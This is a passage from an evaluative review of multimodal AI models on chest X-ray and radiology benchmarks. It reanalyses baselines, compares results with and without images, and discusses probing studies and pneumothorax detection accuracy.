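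They give no formula for this baseline, and the rules they describe lead to a lower one. On an abnormal image, coin flips get a pair right 25% of the time. On a healthy image, which has only one question about a finding, they are right 50% of the time. The number of healthy images follows from the published totals. All the other kinds of question have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so the surplus of "no" answers must come from the healthy images. There are 57,132 questions, of which 28,003 have the answer "yes", and the surplus is $57{,}132 - 2 \times 28{,}003 = 1{,}126$. The expected score for coin flips is therefore

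$$\frac{1{,}126 \times 0.50 + 5{,}177 \times 0.25}{6{,}303} = 29.5\%.$$

Even this may be too high. In the published paper, an image with several findings gets the average score of its pairs, but in the preprint and the scoring code, a model must get every pair right. For the film with three findings, that means six correct answers. Random guessing would achieve this once in 64 tries, and a model that was right on 90% of individual questions would achieve it on 53% of such films.

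On findings, GPT-4o scored about the same as the 29.5% expected from guessing and GPT-4V scored somewhat better, so "worse than random" is too harsh for these two models on this task, though both scores are too low to reassure a doctor. Every position item is a pair, so coin flips should average no more than 25%, but the paper's baseline for position is 36.48%.

### Scores on chest X-rays alone

An appendix to the paper gives separate scores for chest X-rays, shown here to one decimal place. All are percentages under ProbMed's scoring rules. The last row applies the calculation above to the 3,178 chest X-rays, 974 of which are healthy.

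| Model | Image type | Body part | Any abnormality | Finding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | 53.7 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 42.8 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4V | 91.5 | 67.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 21.4 |
| Med-Flamingo | 80.9 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 32.1 | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 55.4 | 65.5 | 49.5 | 31.8 | 9.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 6.3 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 26.3 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.1 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
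| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.9 | 94.1 | 50.1 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| BiomedGPT | 91.3 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7.1 | 84.0 | 47.9 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-v1 | 28.8 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Random baseline in the paper | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 37.6 | 37.1 |
| Coin flips under the stated rules | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | at most 32.7 | at most 25.0 |

CheXagent, a chest-only model, was the best at detecting abnormalities and naming findings, but among the worst at recognising that the picture showed a chest. A low score can therefore come from an unfamiliar kind of question as well as from a lack of medical knowledge.

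A model that answered "no" to every question about findings, without looking at the films, would be right about all 974 healthy films and score 31%. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher, at 32.1%. On questions about position, no model reached 25%, although overlapping terms among the false positions may have lowered the scores.

The table also mixes the ChestX-ray14 films with about 1,400 figures from papers, and Yan and colleagues do not score the two groups separately. The table therefore cannot show how well a model reads ordinary hospital films, because authors choose figures that illustrate something, and a model may have seen the same figures and captions in training.

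For a doctor, denying a real finding and accepting an invented one are different mistakes: the first is a missed diagnosis, the second a false alarm. Yan and colleagues split the errors of two models in this way, using all types of image but only those on which the model had got the earlier, easier questions right. Of GPT-4V's errors on findings, 52% were denials of a real finding, 42% were acceptances of an invented one and 6% were refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned the other way, with 39% denials and 60% acceptances. On position, 77% of its errors were acceptances of a false location. (GPT-4V's figures for position repeat Gemini's for findings, which looks like a copying error.)

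### ReXVQA and the comparison with residents

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, as in a medical exam, on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems. The questions are based directly on radiologists' reports, without a fixed list of labels. GPT-4o turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into questions, answers and explanations, without access to the X-rays. Radiologists reviewed samples, and the team revised its instructions to GPT-4o through twelve major versions.

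In an early review of 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one correct option. Most of these asked which finding was absent. If a report rules out a pneumothorax and does not mention a fracture, both are probably absent, but only one counts as correct. Another 3.3% contained details that GPT-4o had made up. After corrections, reviewers found two errors in 300 questions.

About 37% of the questions ask about absent findings and 36% about present ones. Another 21% ask for a likely diagnosis, 6% for a location, and 0.4% for measurements or other geometric details. Pal and colleagues tested eight models on the 41,007 questions they had kept private. They left out GPT-4o because it had generated the questions.

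| Model | Overall (%) | Finding present (%) | Finding absent (%) | Diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 83.2 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 76.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 66.6 | 60.7 | 75.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6 | 51.1 | 83.3 | 63.6 |
| Eagle2 | 64.4 | 53.8 | 86.3 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.3 | 62.2 | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 54.7 | 59.2 | 62.7 | 52.7 |
| Phi-3.5 | 47.5 | 36.4 | 79.5 | 62.2 |
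| LLaVA | 26.6 | 36.3 | 24.0 | 21.6 |

Some overall scores do not match the scores for each kind of question. Gemini's reported overall score is 63%, but its scores average about 71% when weighted by the number of questions of each kind. MedGemma's figures are consistent, and it leads with either figure for Gemini.

Several models did much better on absent findings than on present ones, possibly because some absences are easy to guess. Reports routinely rule out the same few conditions, and a model that has learned this pattern may recognise the likely answer from the options. Eagle2 scored highest on absent findings but answered barely half of the questions about present ones correctly. MedGemma, the only medically tuned model of the eight, did equally well on both.

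MedGemma outscored three radiology residents, doctors still training as radiologists, in a comparison that attracted attention. On 200 randomly chosen cases, MedGemma scored 83.84%, and the residents scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. Pal and colleagues describe this as a milestone at which AI exceeds "expert human evaluation".

That description overstates the evidence. Residents are not yet experts, and none of the readers was a qualified radiologist. The percentages correspond to 166 and 153 correct answers out of 198, so two cases seem to have been left out. If the errors of MedGemma and the resident were independent, two equally good readers would differ by 13 or more questions about one time in ten. The gap between MedGemma and the other two residents is too large to attribute to chance.

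A more basic doubt is whether the comparison between the residents and the model measured skill at reading films. The reference answers come from hospital reports, which can draw on more than the film. Pal and colleagues also found that the residents agreed with one another more than they agreed with the models. When three residents choose the same option and it differs from the reference answer, the fault may be in the question or in the original report. A model that is good at predicting what reports contain could outscore the residents on such questions without reading films better than they do. A text-only model, which receives no film, has since achieved the highest score on ReXVQA, as a later section describes.

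### GEMeX: answers with a marked region

Asking a model to point to its evidence makes guessing harder. *GEMeX* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 1,605,575 questions about 151,025 films from the MIMIC-CXR collection. Each reference answer comes with a written reason and a marked region of the film.

The regions come from an existing dataset that links sentences in reports to parts of the chest. Those links were often imprecise, such as when one sentence was tied to both "right lung" and "right lower lung zone". With advice from radiologists, Liu and colleagues drew up a list of 30 regions and used a medical language model to assign each sentence to one of them. In a test on 100 reports, the model assigned about 98.4% of the sentences correctly. GPT-4o then wrote eleven questions per report: three open questions, two yes-or-no questions, three multiple-choice questions with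 one correct option, and three that could have several.

For the test set, radiologists reviewed 3,291 questions on 300 X-rays. They corrected about ten answers and three locations, and wrote about 600 more questions. The low correction rate is encouraging, but the radiologists could see the existing answers while checking them, which is also a weakness of REVEAL-CXR.

Of twelve existing models, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had some of the best scores. It answered 59.3% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 48.8% for random answers. It did much better relative to chance on questions with several correct options, where it scored 49.1% and random answers scored 7.5%. Depending on the kind of question, it scored between 71 and 98 for the content of its answers and reasons, but only between 18 and 29 for the location of the regions it marked. Most of the other models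 have no location score.

This gap between words and location is a warning sign, but even a correct region is weak evidence that a model detected the finding. The regions are standard parts of the anatomy, such as the left lower lung, rather than outlines of the abnormality. A model that has learned that effusions collect at the base of the lung could often mark the right region without detecting any fluid.

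### CheXpercept: following the outline of a finding

*CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test that uses outlines of the findings. It has 10,400 questions on 2,100 films and covers cardiomegaly, pneumonia, atelectasis, opacity, consolidation, edema and effusion. Pneumothorax is missing because the software that drew the outlines could not outline it reliably. Six medical experts kept only the outlines that followed the finding precisely, and confirmed that the films in the healthy group were free of the finding.

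The questions come in up to four stages:

1. Is the finding visible? For findings that a film alone cannot establish, such as pneumonia, the question is whether anything on it suggests the finding.
2. The film now has an outline drawn on it. Does the outline need a major correction?
3. If so, at which of several coloured points should it expand or shrink, and which of four corrected outlines is best?
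4. With the correct outline in place, how widely does the finding spread, which of 20 lung regions does it touch, how severe is it, and which side is worse?

The answers to stage 4 come from measurements. For instance, a finding's severity depends on whether it covers less than one third of the lung area, one to two thirds, or more.

Choi and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded. Their accuracy figures for stage 1 are hard to interpret, because two-thirds of the films show the finding, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 67%. They also report each model's specificity, which can be used with the accuracy to calculate sensitivity. The table gives sensitivity and specificity for eight of the models. For stages 2 and 4, it gives the share of films on which the model got everything right after the testers had replaced its earlier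 mistakes with correct answers.

| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | Judging the outline (%) | Describing the finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (general) | 91 | 92 | 48.9 | 25.7 |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 93 | 89 | 50.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (general) | 96 | 85 | 50.6 | 16.0 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 89 | 91 | 48.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (general) | 95 | 81 | 57.1 | 35.3 |
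| GPT-5.4 (general) | 85 | 83 | 54.7 | 31.5 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 72 | 86 | 50.9 | 4.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 100 | 0 | 49.3 | 0.8 |

The best models had a balanced accuracy of about 90% at the first stage. This is a large advance on the models in ProbMed, though the two tests are not directly comparable. The experts also made the task easier than clinical practice by removing films with blurred outlines and films that were doubtfully healthy. MedGemma 1.5 4B answered "yes" to every question, but anyone who saw only its raw accuracy of 66.8%, without knowing the mix of films, would have missed this.

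In the second stage, half of the outlines were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly higher. The third stage was harder, with a top score of 10.9% after earlier errors were corrected. Scores were low partly because models had to get every part of a stage right. When GPT-5.4 only had to pick the best of four corrected outlines, it succeeded 69.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the worse side in 87.7% of cases.

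So the newer general models can identify a good deal about a finding's position and extent, but not precisely enough for these tasks. The main results don't include a doctor for comparison, so it is unclear how precise a doctor would be. A radiologist might also be unsure whether an outline needs "major" correction.

### Why the sets disagree about medical training

The medically tuned MedGemma beat every general model by more than 16 points on ReXVQA. On CheXpercept, the medical models at best matched the general ones at detecting a finding and were far worse at describing it. Choi and colleagues suspect that medical training teaches models the patterns of medical text more than it improves their perception of the image. This would explain both results, since GPT-4o wrote ReXVQA's questions from reports, while the answers in CheXpercept's later stages come from the shape of an outline.

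There are other explanations. The general models in ReXVQA were older and mostly small, and their successors may have caught up. The versions of MedGemma also differed. Coloured points and overlaid outlines are unlike anything in ordinary medical training data, so a medical model might see the finding but fail to follow the instructions. CheXagent's trouble with the word "chest" in ProbMed shows that this happens. The first stage of CheXpercept is the fairest comparison because it has neither points nor outlines, and the best medical and general models were about equal at that stage.

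Comparing raw scores between sets is no help in deciding the matter, because a model can earn very different scores without looking at the film:

| Set | Task | Blind strategy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbMed | Findings on chest X-rays | Always "no" | 31% |
| ReXVQA | One of four options | Random choice | 25% |
| GEMeX | Yes-or-no questions | Random choice | 49% |
| GEMeX | Several correct options | Random choice | 7.5% |
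| CheXpercept | Is the finding visible? | Always "yes" | 67% |

A "yes" is also less likely to be right in a hospital, where a smaller share of films are abnormal than in the test. In CheXpercept, 96% of Qwen3.5-122B's "yes" answers are right, but only 75% would be if 21% of patients had the finding.

These question sets are most useful for comparing models on the same questions under the same rule, and for exposing habits such as always answering "yes". They are much weaker evidence that a model's correct answers come from the X-ray. A language model can use clues in the wording of a question, which the simple blind strategies in the table ignore. Measuring how much those clues help requires a text-only control, in which the model gets the same question without the image.

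## Radiology examinations with and without the images

Most questions in radiology examinations combine a short patient history, one or more images and a list of possible answers, so researchers can remove the images and test a model on the text alone as a control. A model that scores almost as well without the images as with them gets most of its marks from medical knowledge and clues in the text. Such results have led many researchers to suspect that multimodal models have radiological knowledge but interpret images poorly.

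### The Japanese board examination

Doctors need at least five years of radiology training before they can sit the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 233 questions from this exam, once with the images and once without. Each question has five options, and about one in ten requires choosing two correct options, so random guessing would score about 19%. The official answers are not public, so at least three board-certified radiologists had to agree on each reference answer.

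OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Only two of the eight models had a statistically significant gain with the images. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 59% to 70%, and GPT-4.5 rose from 59% to 67%. Two other models did slightly worse with the images.

The same group then added the 2025 examination and tested three models released in November 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a baseline. The table shows their results for 327 questions, from *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026). The last column, calculated from their counts, compares the net gain with the number of questions that the model got wrong without images.

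| Model | Text only (%) | With images (%) | Net gain as a share of text-only errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 85.3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3 | 76.8 | 22 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5 | 70.9 | 25 |

GPT-5.1's gain was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's gain was modest but significant, the first significant gain for a Claude model in this group's studies. Gemini 3 Pro without images outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro with them, so a higher mark on a radiology examination can come entirely from better handling of text. That caution still applies, although newer versions have since replaced all of these models.

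Miki and colleagues tested whether the right images mattered by pairing each of the 94 questions from 2025 with the images from another, randomly chosen question. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 correctly with the right images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones, so its gain did not come merely from having an image attached. The test is crude, though, because a question about the lungs might be paired with a brain scan.

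Five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 examination reconstructed their answers three months later and scored between 65% and 83%, with an average of 72%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% with the images and 77% without them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% without them, so both models beat the radiologists' average without seeing an image. Five people's recollections allow only a rough comparison, but these results suggest that a model can reach the passing range of an image-reading examination from the text alone.

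Neither study provides much evidence about chest X-rays. Only 13 of the first 233 questions included an X-ray of any part of the body. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11 of them right with images and 9 without, and o3 got 11 right with images and 10 without.

### Right answers with poor descriptions

In both studies, two radiologists also rated the models' explanations from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) without knowing which model had written them. In the first study, their median ratings were 4 and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 and 4.5 for o3, 3 and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 2 and 2 for GPT-4 Turbo. Although o3 had the higher examination mark, one radiologist rated Gemini's explanations significantly better than o3's.

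In the second study, the radiologists rated the image descriptions separately. The average rating was 2.5 or less for 13 of Gemini 3 Pro's 94 descriptions, 27 of Claude Opus 4.5's, 34 of GPT-5.1's and 35 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 answered 19 of the 94 questions wrongly, so at least 15 of its correct answers came with a poorly rated description. By the same subtraction, the minimum is 8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro.

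One of these questions concerned a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary. The cyst had a solid nodule in its wall that could be mistaken for cancer. All four models chose the correct, benign diagnosis. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side. Only Gemini 3 Pro explained why the nodule was probably harmless. Two of the five radiologists got the question wrong.

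Of the 109 low-rated descriptions, 47 reported an abnormality that did not exist, 37 described a real abnormality badly, and 22 missed the abnormality. The other three, all from GPT-5.1, did not interpret the images at all. Miki and colleagues point out that a different prompt might have drawn better descriptions from GPT-5.1. They also note that some ratings may be too high, because a model can guess a plausible description from the question and happen to be right.

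### Written questions against image questions

Other examination studies compare scores on questions with and without images. Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, used 106 questions from the American College of Radiology's 2022 in-training examination for residents. Five multimodal models scored between 65.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 76.4% (Gemini 3 Pro) overall. They scored 88% to 95% on the 42 text-only questions and 47% to 64% on the 64 image questions. Each model got seven to nine of the ten chest questions right, but four of those ten had no image.

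All five models scored higher than the earlier averages that Huang and colleagues cite for residents on this examination, which were 52.8% in the second year after medical school and 61.9% in the third. In the models' total scores, near-perfect marks on written questions made up for much weaker marks on questions with images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in November 2026. They tested five models on a benchmark of 298 questions in Chinese and English. The models answered 85% to 98% of written questions correctly and 64% to 86% of image questions. On the 44 questions with an X-ray image, accuracy ranged from 59% for Llama 4 Maverick to 86% for Gemini 3 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao.

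Two radiologists also checked the models' reasoning on the 198 image questions. The models almost always recognised the type of image and the part of the body, but identified the abnormality in only 68% to 88% of cases. Every model did better at stating where the abnormality was (85% to 95%) than at identifying it, perhaps because the location was often clear from the question.

The gap in scores between written and image questions is weaker evidence of poor image reading than the Japanese comparison, because the two sets contain different questions and the image questions might be harder. Neither study tested the models on the image questions with the images removed, so neither shows how many of the marks on those questions depended on the images.

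### Putting the image into words

If a model has the knowledge but reads images poorly, it should do better when given a description of the image. Yan and colleagues tested this on ProbMed, where GPT-4o had the highest overall score but did no better than guessing on findings. They gave open models GPT-4o's descriptions of the images, and accuracy rose by 9.44 points on average. They concluded that poor visual understanding was a major limitation of these models.

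Another of their experiments casts doubt on how much of the gain came from GPT-4o's descriptions. Each model wrote its own description of the image and then used it to answer, a form of step-by-step reasoning. This gave the model no new information, yet accuracy rose by an average of 6.51 points. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, about a point below GPT-4o's ordinary score, while GPT-4o lost 3.55 points. If the two averages are comparable, roughly two-thirds of the 9.44-point gain could have come from having any description at all.

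The rest of the gain has several possible causes too. ProbMed's overall score includes easy questions about the type of image, which GPT-4o almost always got right and LLaVA-v1.6 rarely did. A description that begins "This chest X-ray shows" answers those questions without giving any information about disease. A description can also supply medical knowledge. If it includes "a white area at the left base, suggesting pneumonia", the model that reads it doesn't have to detect the white area or interpret it. Even a description without an interpretation selects the relevant details for the model.

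If accuracy improves when the model is given written descriptions, the language model can use the information as text, but the improvement does not show which component failed without them. The image encoder may have failed to capture the finding, the connector may have lost it, or the language model may have received it but not used it.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical thinking with multiple images*, ran a better-controlled version with descriptions by specialists. Their test has 720 teaching cases from Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's peer-reviewed collection, with about eight images and five possible diagnoses per case. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right diagnosis in 57.2% of cases. Accuracy improved when the models received the specialists' findings for each image and a summary of the case. When the models used their own findings and summaries instead,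 accuracy rose only slightly or fell, so the improvement depended on the descriptions being correct.

Yao and colleagues also had people check 202 steps in the models' reasoning. Of the 44 steps with an error, 34 involved misreading the images and 10 faulty reasoning, while gaps in medical knowledge were much rarer. The test probably exaggerates this imbalance because they had removed every case that four text-only models could all solve, which leaves the cases in which the images matter most.

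### Longer reasoning

More reasoning does not reliably make up for a misread image. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning raised scores on general image tests but lowered them on medical ones. Supplying image descriptions from an expert-level model reduced the drop. One explanation for the lower scores is that the model bases the rest of its reasoning on an early mistake about the image.

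Newer models show a similar split. *Sage-Med* (2026) compares eight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, with 21 models that do not write out intermediate steps. The reasoning models scored 16.0% higher on tests of knowledge and 9.6% higher on medical reasoning, but slightly lower on a broad group of image tests (65.9% against 67.7%). The two groups also differ in size and maker, but the comparison includes four pairs of Qwen3-VL models that differ only in reasoning mode. In all four pairs, the reasoning version did better on knowledge and worse on images.

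Two further studies also separate knowledge from perception. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones cut the scores for medical knowledge in the models' explanations by 19% to 26%, and the scores for perception and for linking facts to the case by 32% to 76%. *RadSight* (2026) describes a series of progressively simpler tasks, from writing a report to making a diagnosis to describing a single abnormality. Models that failed at the complex tasks often failed at the simple ones too, which suggests that many wrong diagnoses begin with a basic error of perception.

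### Information that does not reach the answer

Researchers can test whether a model has registered a finding that it denies. The usual method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the model. For each film, the researchers record a list of internal values $h$ and calculate

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $s$ is positive for films with the finding and negative for films without it. If the probe also works on new films, the internal values carry information about the finding, regardless of the model's answer.

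Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used such a probe to investigate failures to detect pneumothorax. They asked small open models about 432 ChestX-ray14 films labelled with the condition, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time. Their answers often named the signs of a collapsed lung and then described them as absent. On a second set of 432 films, on which radiologists had outlined the pneumothorax, both models again detected none, not even the 144 largest.

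Yet a linear probe could detect pneumothorax from the internal values of both models. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represent the finding weakly and then suppress it when they answer. The suppression was strong in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6% on ChestX-ray14 films with a pneumothorax. It never answered "yes" to any of four rewordings of the prompt, and a version with ten times as many parameters found only 19 of the 432 cases.

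A third model, Lingshu-7B, found 67% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 and 86% of those in the second set. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medically tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Further medical training can therefore bring out an ability that the original model does not show, but does not guarantee it.

A successful probe does not prove that the model detected the pneumothorax. The probe learns from labelled examples, which the model did not have when it answered. The probe can also use anything that accompanies the label, such as the chest drains on many of the ChestX-ray14 films.

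*MedProb* (2026) applies probes to a wider range of medical images and finds other cases in which the model's internal values indicate the right answer but its written answer is wrong. In one pathology example, the model correctly described the shape and colour of the tissue but gave a false account of disease based on them, while the probe got the answer right. When the probe and the written answer are both wrong, *MedProb* attributes the failure to perception. That is plausible but not certain, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

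Good medical knowledge combined with poor image perception may only partly explain these results. The image encoder probably misses the finding in some cases. In others, it passes on at least some of the information and the model still gives the wrong answer, so a better encoder alone might not help.

### Adding a classifier's results

Another way to compensate for weak image reading is to leave part of it to specialised programs, as *VILA-M3* does with its chest X-ray classifiers. Nath and colleagues tested the system with and without the classifiers on the 1,962 ChestX-ray14 films that a panel of radiologists had relabelled for Google. The table gives the average F1 score (0 to 100) for fracture, pneumothorax and lung opacity.

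| Size of *VILA-M3* (parameters) | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 48.4 | 51.3 |
| 8 billion | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| 13 billion | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| 40 billion | 47.1 | 51.3 |

Adding the classifiers raised *VILA-M3*'s average score by 1.3 to 5.0 points, but the combined system was only about one point better than the classifiers alone, which scored 50.0. The results for single findings suggest that *VILA-M3* often followed the classifiers even when its own answers were better. For pneumothorax, the two largest versions both scored 55.9 without the classifiers, which scored 50.4 on their own. With the classifiers, the two versions dropped to 51.5 and 53.9.

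On CheXpert films, where *VILA-M3* alone already beat the classifiers, adding the classifiers' results raised the average score of three versions by 1.6 to 5.7 points and lowered that of the fourth by 0.9. Adding them made almost no difference to the quality of full written reports. A classifier's results can help a model detect findings it would otherwise miss, but the model also has to identify the classifier's errors.

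### From examination marks to clinical skill

A model may do well on an examination because its training data included the questions. Liu and colleagues found that some of the questions in their bilingual benchmark were online, word for word or nearly so. The Japanese questions are available only to members of the Japan Radiological Society, which makes a leak less likely but does not rule it out.

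The 2025 Japanese examination is a partial test of whether the models relied on memorised questions, because it took place in August 2025, after the training data of Gemini 3 Pro (January 2025) and GPT-5.1 (September 2024) ended. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88% on it and 84% on the older examinations, and GPT-5.1 scored 80% and 73%. Models that relied on memorised questions should have done worse on the new examination. The 2025 questions may have been easier, but there is no sign in these results that memorisation explains the high marks.

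Answer options also give models help that doctors do not have in practice. While building their test, Yao and colleagues noticed that the correct diagnosis was the longest of the five options in more than half of the cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher on those cases, so the researchers removed some of them. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 86.8% on written multiple-choice questions and 3.9% on open-ended clinical reasoning. The two tasks differ in many ways besides format, so the missing options account for only part of that gap.

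The written history can also give too much away. Yao and colleagues discarded 137 cases because the history named the diagnosis or mentioned it as a possibility, and another 1,074 because all four text-only models solved them. Using the history is legitimate, since radiologists use it too. But an examiner writes a history that leads to one answer, whereas the request for a real chest X-ray may contain little more than "fever, evaluate for pneumonia". A model that depends on the history will therefore have less information in a hospital than in an examination.

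Examiners also choose the images, and they rarely choose normal ones. Miki and colleagues point out that radiologists in practice have to find the important abnormalities among large numbers of normal images, which the Japanese examination did not test. This matters because the most common fault in the models' descriptions was inventing abnormalities, which would be false alarms on normal films.

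## Studies of hospital patients, finding by finding

Studies of hospital patients can measure false alarms if they include normal films, but some include none. Researchers take films from a hospital's archive or a public collection, ask a model about one finding, and compare its answers with a CT scan, a radiologist's reading or a dataset label. The studies are retrospective: doctors had already treated the patients, so the model's answers didn't affect their care.

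### Pneumothorax

Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, collected chest X-rays from 172 emergency patients in Ankara with CT-confirmed pneumothorax. They left out patients who already had a chest drain, so the models could not use drains as a clue. They told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 that the patient had breathlessness or chest pain, and asked about each X-ray on three different days.

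GPT-4o answered correctly all three times for 69.6% of the 148 patients over 12 and 20.8% of the 24 younger patients. Among the patients over 12, it answered correctly all three times for 81.6% of large pneumothoraces (a gap of at least 3 cm at the top of the lung) and 42.2% of small ones.

Requiring all three answers to be right is a strict standard. In the published counts, 85% of GPT-4o's individual answers were right for patients over 12, and 49% were right for younger patients. Gemini 2.0 answered consistently on all 103 large pneumothoraces in patients over 12, but for 41 of them it was wrong every time.

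Every patient had a pneumothorax, so the study measured only sensitivity. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often GPT-4o would have said "yes" for a patient with chest pain but no pneumothorax.

*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) covers 10,675 chest X-rays from a public dataset. GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet all had a specificity above 90%, but none found more than 36% of the pneumothoraces in any size group, even the largest. Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%, only slightly above the 77.7% that always answering "no" would have scored, since 77.7% of the X-rays had no pneumothorax.

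GPT-4o performed very differently in these two studies, for several possible reasons. In the Ankara study, the prompt mentioned chest pain, and the researchers had primed the model with medical textbooks. The Ankara diagnoses were also based on both the X-ray and the CT scan, which probably excluded pneumothoraces too faint to see on an X-ray. In the larger study, GPT-4o was given only the X-ray and had to reply with a single digit. If mentioning chest pain merely made the model more likely to answer "yes", its sensitivity would rise even if it read the X-rays no better. Testing this would require a comparison with healthy patients who had the same symptoms.

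In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the chest X-rays of 190 children and teenagers with a pneumothorax and 190 without, from a hospital in Taipei. Its sensitivity was 57% to 61%, depending on the prompt, and its specificity was 96% to 98%. It found 75% to 79% of the pneumothoraces classed as large by the 3 cm rule, but only 18% to 22% of the small ones.

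If 20 in 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, a model with a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 97% would find 12, miss 8 and raise 29 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be higher, because the healthy films in Taipei showed no significant abnormality, and emergency patients often have something else wrong with their lungs.

Software built to detect pneumothorax also struggles with small ones. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, one such program read X-rays of patients lying on their backs and detected 44.9% of the pneumothoraces that were small on CT and 97.4% of those that were large. The limits of X-rays may therefore partly explain why small pneumothoraces are missed, but they explain less well why ChatGPT-5 missed a quarter of the large ones.

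### Heart size, fluid and nodules

Recent models differ greatly in how readily they report a finding. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on CheXpert films. For each of cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, they used 750 films with the finding and 750 without. The models answered "present" or "absent" and gave a confidence $c$ from 0 to 100. The researchers converted this to a probability that the finding was there, $c/100$ for "present" and $1 - c/100$ for "absent", and calculated an AUC from the probabilities.

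| Model | Edema: sensitivity (%) | Edema: specificity (%) | Effusion: sensitivity (%) | Effusion: specificity (%) | Effusion: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3 | above 97 | 42.4 | above 97 | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 86.3 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3 | 24.1 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 0.770 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest AUC for all three findings, yet it missed about 718 of the 750 films with edema. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the films, while sensitivity and specificity also depend on its operating point, the estimated likelihood at which its answer switches from "absent" to "present". GPT-5.4 usually answered "absent" even when the film showed edema, but it tended to do so with less confidence than when the film showed none. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error, reporting edema on three-quarters of the films that had none.

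GPT-5.4's operating point also seems to vary from test to test. On CheXpercept, it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 83%. CheXpercept has clearer films and different wording, and either could explain the gap, so a single pair of figures for GPT-5.4 on chest X-rays would mean little.

Two features of Haupt and colleagues' design limit how far their figures apply to patients. The researchers took their reference answers from labelling software rather than from radiologists. They also excluded films positive for more than one of the three findings, although heart failure often causes all three together.

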